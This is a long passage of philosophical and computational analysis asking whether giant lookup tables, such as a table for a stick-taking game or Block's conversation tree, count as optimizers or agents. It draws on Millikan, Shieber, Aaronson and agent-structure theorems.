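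Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would not adapt. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the training process is part of an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't one. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

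This view doesn't quite match either account of the table's past, because it treats the table and its maker together as the agent. The historical account attributes the optimization to the table, and the causal-origin account attributes it to the maker. It also doesn't matter that somebody deleted the search program on Monday night, because the test is what the table would have contained if the program had received different rules.

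The result depends on how the experimenter describes the system. In this framework, a decision rule connects what a system observes with what it does. The larger stick table has a second set of 21 rows and an input that indicates which game rule is in force. If the experimenter counts that input among the table's observations, the table's decision rule stays the same when the game changes, so the table is not an agent. If the experimenter records only piles and moves, the table starts making different moves from the same piles when the game changes, so it looks like an agent.

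Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision depends on which other variables are in the model. Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* says the method for finding agents works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey observes that the definition works well when the variables divide cleanly into ordinary variables and the mechanisms that govern them. This division is hard to maintain with lookup tables, because a programmer can turn any fact about how the game works into another input.

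### A table that nobody made

Now suppose that no one fills the table. A machine sets each of its L bits by tossing a fair coin, and the result happens to be a good table. The probability of getting any particular table in this way is

$$2^{-L}$$

For the stick table, L is 42 and the probability is one in 4.4 trillion. Böck's Connect Four table takes up 89.6 GB, or about 717 billion bits, so its probability would be 2 to the power of minus 717 billion.

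Suppose that the coins produce the stick table exactly. This table wins every game in which it moves first from 21 sticks. On the historical account, it still isn't an optimizer, although an identical table from the search program is. On the causal-origin account, no optimization took place anywhere. The test from *Discovering Agents* gives a similar result. The coins would have landed the same way if the rules had been different, so even together with the coins, the table is like the rock in the pipe.

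Block and Yudkowsky both considered accidental tables. For Block, an accidental conversation machine is just as unintelligent as one that programmers filled. The programmers' table seems intelligent because its replies echo those of intelligent people, while the accidental one seems intelligent only by coincidence. Yudkowsky thinks a table drawn by pure chance would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. For him, the table itself isn't conscious either way, and its origin determines only whether there is a conscious process behind it. The causal-origin account treats optimization the same way.

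A stranger consequence of the historical account is that a table produced by luck is a different kind of thing from an identical table that wasn't. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar case in 1987, which Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman goes home, seems to recognize Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it can't recognize anyone, because it has never met anyone, and he did not see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

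Millikan had imagined an accidental double of this kind in 1984, and also denied that it would have beliefs or hopes. Davidson was concerned that the double had no personal history, but Millikan's main reason was that it had no evolutionary history. The accidental stick table lacks both kinds of history, because it did not come from working through the game and isn't a copy of earlier tables that people kept because those tables won.

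According to Millikan, Swampman's organs work properly or improperly only relative to somebody's interests. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Likewise, the accidental table's numbers, 1, 2, 3, 1 and so on, could just as well be a rhythm for a drummer. They represent numbers of sticks in the game only if someone uses them to play it.

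Many philosophers can't accept this conclusion about Swampman. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who rejected teleosemantics, the view that the content of a thought depends on functions of this historical kind. Swampman was their most important reason. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold. It seems to have a purpose, and could fool even an expert, but it lacks the history that a purpose consists in. In the real world, anything that complex and useful does have such a history, so its abilities are a reliable sign that it has a function.

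The comparison with gold works only if a thing's history explains something important about it. Otherwise the dispute might be only about words. Millikan recalls a story by the philosopher William James, in which campers walk round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards them. They have been to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind its back. Usually a person who goes round something does both, so ordinary usage doesn't settle whether they have gone round the squirrel. Similarly, tables that play well nearly always have a suitable history, so ordinary usage may not settle whether a table that arose by accident is an "optimizer".

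Millikan argues that the dispute about people and Swampman is more than verbal. Members of a species resemble each other because their genes are copies and selection weeds out many of the changes. A student can therefore learn about frogs in general by dissecting one. No such process connects Swampman with human beings, so even if he shares their traits, the science of human psychology doesn't apply to him.

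The history of a table can also support predictions. Suppose someone has checked the rows for 1 to 10 sticks and found the search program's move in each. If the program filled the table, the other 11 rows should be right too, since the same procedure produced them all. If coins filled it, each remaining row has one chance in four of matching the program's move, and the chance that all 11 match is

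$$\frac{1}{4^{11}} = \frac{1}{4{,}194{,}304}$$

A table's history therefore gives information about rows that nobody has read, which matters for a giant table because no one could check every row. But someone who has read all 21 rows of the stick table already knows how it will play, so learning its history won't improve their prediction. The predictive value of history is a good reason to investigate where a table came from, but a weaker reason to make its origin part of the definition of an optimizer.

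### If every possible table exists

One reply to Yudkowsky is that the philosopher could simulate a separate universe for every possible table. One of the 2ᴸ universes would be certain to contain the table that talks like a given person, so that table could exist without a conscious designer or a lucky draw. For the stick game, a short program could instead print all 4.4 trillion tables, including the 243 that play perfectly.

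The printout wouldn't help anyone win, because they would still have to find one of those 243. To identify one table among 2ᴸ, they would need a number L bits long, and the table itself is no longer than that. They could also test random tables until they found a perfect one, which would take about 18 billion attempts on average. But that would be a search that selects for winning, so the optimization would have moved from filling the table to finding it.

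The simulated universes are a harder case, because their inhabitants don't choose a table. Someone in one of them might play against a perfect table and lose, although no process had selected that table for winning. Tracing the table's improbability back therefore need not lead to an optimizer, and Garrabrant's conjecture has exceptions unless the philosopher who draws attention to that universe counts as an optimizer.

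It could still hold with high probability. Suppose a player finds that an unfamiliar stick table is perfect and considers only two explanations, that somebody made it to win or that coins filled it. Even if the player had thought beforehand that there was only one chance in a million that somebody made it, the odds in favour of a maker are now

$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{1/18{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 18{,}000$$

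to one. (This leaves out the tiny difference between a million to one and 999,999 to one.) For a table as large as Böck's, the odds would be overwhelming on almost any starting assumption.

### Keeping a table and reusing it

A table produced by accident can acquire a history later. Suppose its owner tries it, sees that it wins, and keeps it for that reason. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests a condition for minds that fits this case, namely that a structure's continued presence has the kind of cause that gives things functions. Luck produced the table's rows, but they are still there because the table wins. If the historical account adopts this condition, the table becomes an optimizer when its owner decides to keep it, although none of its rows change. The table and its owner also pass the test from *Discovering Agents* if the owner would have thrown the table away under different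 rules.

This case is harder for the causal-origin account. The owner compared two options, keeping the table and throwing it away, but a single choice between two options can supply only one bit. The other 33 of the 34 bits came from luck. Some optimization took place, but it explains very little of how well the table plays.

Someone with a different goal can also use a table. Suppose a grandmother plays the stick game with a small child and wants to lose. They play by the opposite rule, so whoever takes the last stick loses. She goes first from 21 sticks and follows the search program's table, unchanged. Following the table guarantees that she takes the last stick whatever the child does, so she loses every game.

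Millikan distinguishes a thing's function from what it functions as. A rock can function as a paperweight, although holding down paper is not what it is for. The grandmother's table functions as a way to lose to children, but its function is still to win the original game. But if toy shops began selling copies because children could beat them, the function of the later copies would be to lose. On the historical account, two tables with identical rows could therefore be optimizers with opposite goals.

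The causal-origin account requires identifying what each process was optimizing for. The search program selected moves that lead to taking the last stick. The grandmother selected a table that would let the child win. If she chose it from two tables in a drawer, her choice supplied one bit, and the program had already supplied the 34 bits in the rows. She may not know how to force a loss herself, and the program contains no information about the child. If the child asks to play by the original rule, the table will start winning, and only the grandmother can correct this by putting it back in the drawer.

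## Whether the size of the table matters

The stick table fits on an index card, but a table of replies for an hour's conversation would not fit in the universe. Some people conclude that such a table is a bad guide to what intelligence is. They think intelligence is partly the ability to do a job with limited time and memory, so nobody should draw lessons from a machine with unlimited amounts of either. One could make the same argument about optimizing.

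### Counting the conversations

Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, so the number of possible strings is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles. The count of strings overstates the number of sensible conversations, because it includes strings in which the replies have nothing to do with the questions. Block's tree version also needs only one reply at each point, so the number of conversations depends only on the interrogator's 50 sentences. That leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete conversations, still 10⁶⁷⁰ times the number of particles.

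Yudkowsky's count in *GAZP vs. GLUT* uses a smaller vocabulary, the 850 words of a simplified language called Basic English. The conversation has 20 remarks of ten words each. That makes 200 positions with 850 possible words in each, and

$$850^{200} \approx 7.65 \times 10^{585}$$

entries. Most of these are gibberish, but the conversation would be over in a minute or two. If the table stores one reply to each remark and only the interrogator's ten remarks vary, the number falls to 850¹⁰⁰, or about 8.7 × 10²⁹².

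McDermott counts what a judge could type in a single turn. With 500 characters and 95 possibilities for each, there are about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ inputs. Restricting the judge to 10,000 common words, with some room for invented names and punctuation, reduces this to about 10³⁶⁷. Fifty turns then allow 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations. (McDermott's paper gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, a slip that makes no difference to the argument.)

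If an interrogator can make b different remarks at each of n turns, the tree has

$$b^n$$

complete paths, and one more turn multiplies the number by b. This is why the assumptions about vocabulary hardly matter. An interrogator who could choose from only 100 remarks at each turn would still have 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations after 50 turns.

### Fast to read, impossible to store

Programmers use tables to save computing time. Yudkowsky's example is a table of 10,000 entries that holds the products of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100. Nobody needs one for multiplication, but such a table can be worthwhile if a program often uses a function with few possible inputs. It can also be useful when delays matter less while the program is starting up than they do afterwards.

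The three programs for the stick game show how differently time and storage can behave. With 100 sticks, they need roughly the following:

| Program | Work for the first move | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Search without shortcuts | 1.8 × 10²⁶ lines of play | The rules of the game |
| Table | One lookup | 100 rows |
| Remainder rule | One division | One line |

The table needs about ten times as many rows for each digit added to the pile size. A hundred rows are enough for piles of up to two digits, but covering every pile size of up to 100 digits would take about 10¹⁰⁰ rows. The remainder rule would still need only the last two digits, because 100 is a multiple of four.

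Block's conversation tree is similar. The machine follows one branch after each remark, so it gets through a 50-turn conversation with 50 choices, even though the tree has 10⁷⁵⁰ ends. His other version searches the whole list of strings for matches, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the list.

Looking up a row in a giant table takes few steps, but it can still take a long time because the signal has to cross the table. If each row took up only as much room as an atom, about 10⁻³⁰ cubic metres, a cube holding 10¹⁰⁰ rows would be more than 20 million light years along each side. A signal from the far corner would take more than 20 million years to arrive. The cube would also collapse under its own gravity.

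McDermott shows that the machine doesn't need much memory. It only has to keep track of its place in the tree, and a number identifying that place takes less than eight kilobytes. But it also needs circuits to move it from each place to the next, and for a random function the number of components grows exponentially with the number of bits. A person's replies are not random, so a compact circuit might produce them, but a machine with such a circuit would be computing its replies rather than looking them up.

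### Can an impossible machine refute a definition?

Block answers the objection that his machine is impossible by saying that it only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus is a counterexample even if no one has ever drawn one.

Block's opponents might reply that they are proposing a background principle for psychology rather than analysing a concept, and that the principle should be judged by the success of the theories built on it. Block answers that nobody has given a reason to expect success, and that the record of behaviourist psychology suggests the opposite. He adds that such a principle would be a law of psychology, whereas the table conflicts with laws of physics, such as limits on how much information fits into a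 given space. People might still think as they do now if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. A world with different physics could therefore contain both ordinary human minds and a working table, and in that world the principle would be false.

In a note, Block considers a weaker claim, that under the actual laws of nature the intelligent things are exactly those with the capacity to reply sensibly. This correlation would need an explanation. If the explanation is that intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and that anything with this structure can converse, Block thinks we should identify intelligence with the structure. This reply works even if no table could ever exist, because conversation could be excellent evidence of intelligence in our universe without being what intelligence consists in.

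Block also tries to make the machine more feasible. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, a store the size of a human head could hold any amount of information, and creatures the size of electrons could write it down. More realistically, he suggests using Basic English and not demanding perfection, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small set of trees with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist.

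McDermott objects to the tricks for shrinking the table. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete tree needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A programmer can store the name and use one branch for all of them, but then the program has begun to keep track of facts. With enough tricks like this, it becomes an ordinary attempt at artificial intelligence, and it is no longer obvious that it doesn't think. McDermott therefore insists that anyone who uses the argument must use a complete table. That seems fair, because Block's verdict is so convincing only when the machine just retrieves finished replies, and every trick that shrinks the table makes this description less accurate.

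### Averting the explosion

Another objection comes from AI research. Block quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, who saw the job of intelligence as preventing an "exponential explosion of search". If every step in a problem multiplies the possibilities by ten, ten steps produce ten billion, and a system that must examine them all soon runs out of time. Knowledge of the problem can make this search unnecessary. Someone can solve 7x + 4 = 3x + 12 by subtracting 3x and 4 from both sides and dividing by four, which gives x = 2 without trying any numbers.

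Daniel Dennett pressed this objection at a conference in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. The objection leads to an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Dennett told Block that he accepted the amended definition.

According to Block, this concedes the main point. Two machines could have the same capacity to reply, though one uses a method that explodes combinatorially and the other doesn't. Only the second would be intelligent under the amended definition, so intelligence would depend on how a machine produces its behaviour, which is psychologism. He is right that this abandons strict behaviourism. But the concession is smaller if the limit is on storage, because one can often check a machine's size without knowing how it works, and a machine that fits into a room does not contain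 10⁷⁵⁰ rows.

Block then presents a dilemma about the word "averts", which could mean either that the method never explodes, however long the task, or that it explodes too late to matter. Suppose one method takes n³ steps for a problem of length n and another takes 2ⁿ. For n = 9, the first takes 729 steps and the second only 512. At n = 10 the second becomes slower, and at n = 100 it needs about 10³⁰ steps while the first needs a million. Someone who only has to solve problems up to length nine would still be better off with the method that explodes.

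Block says that if postponing the combinatorial explosion is enough, his machine or some variant of it may last long enough to pass a reasonable test, and it would then count as intelligent under the amended definition. If a thinker has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since human thinking may also depend on methods that would break down on long enough problems.

The second half of the dilemma is stronger. Nobody knows how the demands of human thought grow with the length of a task, and it would be strange if people's intelligence depended on the answer. The first half doesn't work for a complete table, which by the counts above could not get through even a short conversation. To make the first half work, Block needs the hybrid machine, and McDermott's objection to tricks applies to that machine.

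The amended definition also mentions the wrong resource. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) points out that the tree machine's size grows exponentially, but its search time does not. Read literally, Dennett's condition therefore does not exclude the machine.

Finally, Block calls the condition ad hoc, because someone may think of another unintelligent machine that satisfies it. His example is a machine that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. If it can do this for an hour, it could probably do it for ten years with the same equipment, since it only has to keep solving the same equations. This example is less convincing than the table, because many people would say that a complete simulation of a thinking person does think. Block made similar claims about machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychology, but according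 to Shieber, he said in 2002 that this went too far.

If an optimizer had to avoid exponential explosion, the search program wouldn't qualify, because each additional stick multiplies its work by about 1.84. The remainder rule would qualify, although it compares nothing. Hardly anyone would deny that the search program optimizes, so avoiding exponential explosion can't be necessary for optimizing. It might still be necessary for optimizing intelligently, if intelligence is efficient optimization, as Yudkowsky defines it.

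### Exposing a table in under a minute

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He asks how much would have to be added to a pass to guarantee it. Under his "compact conception," an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. This condition limits storage but not running time. Shieber doesn't consider it ad hoc, because it is a precise way of requiring that the agent has not memorized its replies.

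He then argues that conversation can show whether a machine meets this condition, even though the condition concerns its inside. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier keeps questioning a prover until the chance of being fooled is negligible. Suppose a judge picks k sequences of questions at random from all the possible ones, and that the machine could handle at most half of the possible ones. The chance that it nevertheless does well on three quarters of the sample is less than about

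$$e^{-k/16}$$

For 100 sequences this is about one in 500, and for 1,000 it is about one in 10²⁷. Good results on a large sample are therefore very strong evidence that the machine can also handle questions nobody has asked it.

A table that can handle half of all possible sequences has to store half of them, and Shieber calculates when this becomes physically impossible. He assumes that a bit needs a region at least 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up generously to 10²⁰⁰. If the judge's questions contain m bits of information, there are about 2ᵐ possible sequences, and the table no longer fits when

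$$2^m > 10^{200}, \quad \text{that is, when } m > 664$$

English carries about one bit per character, or five per word, so this is roughly 130 words, which a person speaking at normal speed says in less than a minute. Covering only half of the sequences halves the number of entries in the table, a reduction of just one bit.

More recent physics lowers the limit. The information that a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, which reduces the total for the universe to about 10¹²⁰ bits and the length of the questions to about 80 words. Shieber notes that this limit applies however finely matter can be divided, so the electron-sized scribes would not help in our universe. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, questions of about 800 words would be enough. In *…“blockhead” argument…*, a later blog post about a follow-up paper, Shieber says that no memorizing machine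 could last more than a few seconds.

This is a good reason to believe that nothing in our universe converses using a complete table. But the calculation assumes that questions are drawn at random from all possible sequences, and a table of common conversations has a much better chance against a judge who sticks to small talk. The result also rules out memorization without showing what replaces it. A system that passes must use each thing it stores for many different inputs, but the remainder rule does that too. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that a machine could pass without being intelligent.

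### Whether compactness makes a mind

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses the table to defend the possibility of AI. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human mathematicians can do things no computer can. Aaronson replies that people decide very quickly whether someone they are talking to is conscious, certainly before exchanging 10²⁰ bits. A table of all conversations up to that length is finite, and a computer can in principle reproduce any finite table. So if computers can't pass the Turing test, it must be because they would need too much time, memory or other resources.

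Aaronson then says a critic would have to claim that any program that passes needs running time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, so that the giant table is about as good as a program can get. If so, no computer that fits in the universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson found no compelling evidence for this claim in 2011, and today's chatbots, which can talk for hours using the memory of ordinary data centres, are strong evidence against it. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a different possibility to Aaronson, that a program exists that is efficient to store and run but would take exponential resources to find.

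Aaronson also discusses replies to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word. Critics said that Searle's story encourages people to picture something as simple as a giant table. They argued that we could explain equally good answers from a compact program only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. If these critics are right, two programs could give identical replies, yet only the compact one would be conscious, because of its compactness. The difference between polynomial growth (such as n³) and exponential growth (such as 2ⁿ) would then matter to metaphysics. Aaronson finds this interesting but doesn't take a position.

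The critics' argument supports a weaker claim, that there is reason to expect concepts and reasoning in a compact program. If the program has a mind, that machinery seems a better explanation than its small size. It is also awkward for a mind to depend on a growth rate, which describes what happens as conversations get longer without limit, when every actual person has a finite capacity for conversation, as Aaronson acknowledges in a note. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) is more sceptical about the whole approach, arguing that the table only shows how enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum, and that code which mostly computes, rather than solves, is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind.

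McDermott doesn't think size disqualifies the table, since his conversion of a mind program into if-statements makes the program unimaginably large without changing its replies. He mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek to require that any program taking the Turing test be reasonably small, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. Although the table is enormous, one can describe it briefly by giving the original program and adding "run this on every possible input and write down the results". The requirement would therefore exclude the table if it limited the storage a program uses, but not if it limited the length of the program's shortest description.

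### Counting tables and solving problems

A recent result in computer science might seem to affect these arguments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that any method for solving 3-SAT needs exponential time. (3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of simple logical conditions.) As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported, OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

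$$e^{\,n/\sqrt{\log n}}$$

None of the counts above relies on the hypothesis. They multiply the number of possible remarks at each turn, and Shieber compares the result with a physical limit on storage. He illustrates interactive proofs with a problem about networks that he takes to need exponential time, but his argument about tables doesn't depend on that example. Aaronson's 2011 paper mentions unproved conjectures only to show how hard it is to prove that a task needs a lot of computation.

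The refutation illustrates why the size of a table is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. A table with a row for every way of assigning true or false to n variables still has 2ⁿ rows, but researchers now know a faster way to find the answer. Similarly, nobody can store a reply to each of 10⁷⁵⁰ possible conversations, but it doesn't follow that replying well takes an enormous computer.

Many useful tables are also small enough to build. Böck's Connect Four table fits on an ordinary disk, so it is more than a thought experiment. Anyone who says it doesn't optimize because it uses too much storage has to say how much would be acceptable. A search program for the same game needs far less storage but far more time. Which is cheaper depends on the price of disks and processors, and on how many games people want to play.

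## When behaviour can show that a system is not a table

Shieber's judge can rule out a complete table after about a minute of questions, because a table covering every conversation of that length would not fit in the universe. This leaves open most of the question of how the machine does work. Some researchers want to infer from a system's behaviour that it contains a model of the world and plans with it. The agent-structure problem is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure.

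Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) sets out a version of the problem. An environment sends a policy an observation, the policy responds with an action that changes the environment, and the cycle repeats. Altair imagines running every policy from a large class in every environment from another class, scoring the results and discarding the policies that score badly. Altair then asks what internal structure the remaining policies share. The working guess is a world model that improves as observations come in, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to pick the preferred result.

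The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that kept to the left-hand wall would solve every one without a model or a plan.

Giant lookup tables would also survive the selection, because for any policy that scores well there is a table that takes the same actions. Altair suggests excluding them by limiting the length of the program or by testing policies in more environments than a table has rows for. Both methods require an assumption beyond what an observer has seen.

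Some such assumption is unavoidable, because any finite record of tests is itself a table. If a machine has answered a thousand questions, a program that looked up the same answers in a list would have passed the same tests. A comment under *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* gives a simpler example. A box has a red button and a wire, and the wire carries a current while someone holds the button down. The box may contain an ordinary switch, or it may send a radio signal to a nearby receiver, where a second circuit does some computations and then signals the box to let the current through. The post's author replied that a delay might reveal the radio, but a builder could add the same delay to the switch.

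In robotics, for example, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* compares an explicit table of actions with a diffusion policy, a type of neural network that generates a robot's movements. With little training data, the two performed about equally well, so an observer could not tell from their success rates alone which was controlling the robot.

### A program too short to hold the answers

Suppose a box adds two numbers of up to ten digits each. A table of all the sums needs 10²⁰ rows, while a program that adds digit by digit is short. If the box can add any such pair and its program is small, the program doesn't contain the table.

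Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how small the program has to be. Suppose a table has N entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and entry i occurs nᵢ times. To save space, the program can replace each entry with a code word of lᵢ bits. The table then takes up

$$L = \sum_i n_i\, l_i$$

bits. The program must be able to tell where one code word ends and the next begins, which limits how many can be short:

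$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1$$

One can think of this as a budget. A one-bit code word uses half of it, a two-bit code word a quarter, and so on.

The smallest table spends the whole budget. Lengthening the code word for entry i slightly costs space in proportion to nᵢ and frees part of the budget in proportion to 2 to the power of −lᵢ. In the smallest table, the ratio between these two quantities must be the same for every entry, since otherwise one could save space by lengthening one code word and shortening another. The nᵢ add up to N and the shares of the budget add up to 1, so the ratio is N. This gives lᵢ = log₂(N/nᵢ), and the table needs at least

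$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{N}{n_i}$$

bits. The code that searches the table and decodes the entries takes up more space on top of this.

If the judge has tested m inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different, then N is 2m and each entry occurs once. The minimum is

$$2m \log_2 (2m)$$

Harwood's example is a box that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string of zeros and ones. The judge avoids strings that already end in a thousand zeros, so no output is also an input. Suppose the box's program is 8,000 bits long. A table of 412 pairs needs at least 7,982 bits and would just fit, but 413 pairs need at least 8,004. After 413 correct answers, the program cannot be a table of this kind.

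The bound covers the worst case, in which the programmer knew every question beforehand. If the judge chooses questions at random after the programmer has finished, far fewer are enough. There are about a billion strings of 30 zeros and ones, and a program of 8,000 bits has room for at most 8,000 rows, even at one bit each. The chance that it has a row for the judge's first question is less than one in 130,000.

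As Harwood notes, ruling out a table doesn't prove that the box computes the function the judge has in mind. A program that adds the zeros only to strings shorter than a million digits could pass all 413 tests too.

### Tables that do not store their inputs

Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of every input and output and searches the list for a match. But many tables don't store their inputs. The stick table can store just its 21 moves, in order of pile size, so that the pile size gives the position of the move. At two bits per move, this takes 42 bits. Harwood's formula also counts the 21 pile sizes and gives a minimum of about 152 bits, so a 100-bit limit would seem to rule out the stick table even though the table would fit.

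The gap is much larger for Connect Four. The formula gives a minimum of about 25 TB for Böck's 4.5 trillion positions. The actual table takes 89.6 GB, and even a plain list of outcomes, with the positions in a fixed order, would need only about 900 GB. Anyone who used the bound without checking how the program finds its rows would wrongly conclude that Böck's program contains no lookup table.

The bound is easy to correct for tables that store their answers in a fixed order, because the same formula can be applied to the outputs alone. With m different outputs, the minimum falls to m log₂ m bits, and the judge needs 826 correct answers instead of 413 to rule out a table in the 8,000-bit program. The correction matters more for yes-or-no questions. If half the answers are yes, Harwood's formula rules out a table after about 650 questions, but an ordered list of answers takes only one bit per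 question, so 8,000 answers would fit. Harwood recommends questions with varied answers because those take the most storage.

A reader of the post asked about a table where the row number is a hash of the input, or the remainder after dividing the input by a fixed number, so that many inputs can share a row. Harwood agreed that to exclude tables used anywhere in a program, the test must count only the distinct outputs. The stick game has three possible outputs, so this test could never exclude much.

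The remainder rule can be written as a program that divides the pile by four and looks up the remainder in a table of four moves (1, 1, 2 and 3 for remainders of 0, 1, 2 and 3), which covers piles of every size. Harwood would not call the whole program a lookup table, because no row belongs to one particular input and the division captures something about the function. That seems right, since the division contains almost everything the program has to get right about the game. So a program can look up every move it makes and still not be a table by Harwood's definition.

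Another reader described a program that can check an answer but can't work one out. It does a simple kind of search, testing one candidate after another, like someone who can't solve an equation and tries different numbers. This program too can be far smaller than a table of its answers. A short program that gives many correct answers may therefore calculate them, search for them, or do some of the work and look up the rest.

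### Why the difference matters if the answers are the same

One of Harwood's readers did not see why anyone should care whether a machine uses a table. The reader argued that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. The exceptions would be side effects such as heat, or whether the machine has experiences, and understanding those would require knowing which algorithm it runs, not just whether it uses a table.

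Harwood replied with an example of two AI systems that perform equally well in training. One has learned to compute the best action, and the other has learned a table. Knowing which is which helps predict what they will do on other inputs. The reader answered that if the systems could receive other inputs, they were not really identical.

Harwood then conceded that a finite table with a row for every possible input would not differ from a calculation in any relevant way. The distinction between tables and calculations is useful because interesting systems can receive far more inputs than they can store. A person has no list of all possible sensations, and a language model is smaller than the set of sentences people could type into it. If such a system were a table, it would respond wrongly to some inputs.

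For this reason, a system's internal structure is evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen yet. That is a good reason to look inside a real AI system, but not to treat a complete giant table differently from a planner with the same policy. Harwood's argument therefore supports neither side in the dispute over whether such a table is an optimizer.

The reader's remaining point was that which algorithm a program runs almost always matters more than whether it is a table, and Harwood did not object. The stick game supports the reader, because changing the legal moves defeats the table, the remainder rule, and a search program that still has the old rules. *Behavior versus structure*, from the research group Dovetail, overstates the case for structure when it says that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, because a planner behaves well in new situations only if its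 model still fits them.

### Worlds that outgrow the table

Altair's other remedy, testing policies in more and more environments, leads to a theorem. In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, the mathematician Winter Cross considers a series of finite environments, each containing the one before. No action leads from an older part into a newly added one. Stick piles fit this because a move never makes a pile bigger.

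A policy's score S(n) in the nth environment is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of starting state and goal. At each step, the policy receives the starting state, the goal and everything that has happened so far. A lookup table policy lists an action for finitely many of these inputs and takes a single default action d for all others.

The rows of the table mention only finitely many combinations of start and goal. Call that number c. On these, the table can succeed at most c times. On every other combination, no input that arises will ever match a row, because the start and the goal are part of the input. The policy therefore takes the default action from beginning to end, and does exactly as well as a policy that always takes d. This gives

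$$S_{\text{table}}(n) \le c + S_d(n)$$

As n grows, c stays the same, so in the long run the table's score can't grow faster than its default action's score. If the default action never succeeds, the table's score eventually stops growing. So a policy whose score grows faster than that of every constant action is not a table.

Suppose a player plays one game from each pile size from 1 to n, moving first. Whoever takes the last stick wins, and an illegal move loses. The opponent wins whenever possible, and takes one, two or three sticks at random when the pile is a multiple of four. Always taking three wins for certain from 3 sticks, with probability 1/3 from 7, and with probability 1/9 from 11. The expected number of wins stays below 1.5 however large n is, and the same is true of always taking one or always taking two. A table that covers games starting with up to 21 sticks, and makes the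 same fixed move in all larger games, can therefore score at most 22.5. The remainder rule wins from every pile that isn't a multiple of four, so it wins 23 games when n is 30, and its score keeps growing with n.

Now suppose the opponent always takes one stick from a multiple of four. Always taking three then wins from 3, 7, 11 and so on, which is a quarter of all piles, while the remainder rule wins from three quarters. With 1,000 piles the scores are 250 and 750, but both scores grow in proportion to n. Cross compares policies by growth rate and ignores constant factors, so the remainder rule no longer counts as more robust than every constant action. The theorem as stated doesn't apply here, or anywhere else that a constant action achieves a fixed share of the goals.

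However, the inequality in the proof still limits a table's lead over its default action to c, whatever n is. The remainder rule's lead over always taking three is 500 games at 1,000 piles and 5,000 at 10,000, and its lead over the other two constant actions is even larger, so the rule cannot be a finite table. A policy is therefore not a finite table if its lead over every constant action grows without limit, and the comparison of growth rates is stricter than it needs to be.

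Cross then asks what a policy that isn't a table must look like inside, assuming it runs on a finite automaton. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. Each state has an action, and the machine takes the action of the state it finishes in. A table in this form is a branching tree with a different end point for each row, plus a default state that the machine cannot leave.

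If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, a finite table could list all the other inputs and make that action the default. A policy that is not a table must therefore have at least two actions that infinitely many inputs lead to. For each action, some of these inputs are longer than the number of states, so the machine must revisit a state while reading them. Each action can therefore be reached by a path that contains a loop.

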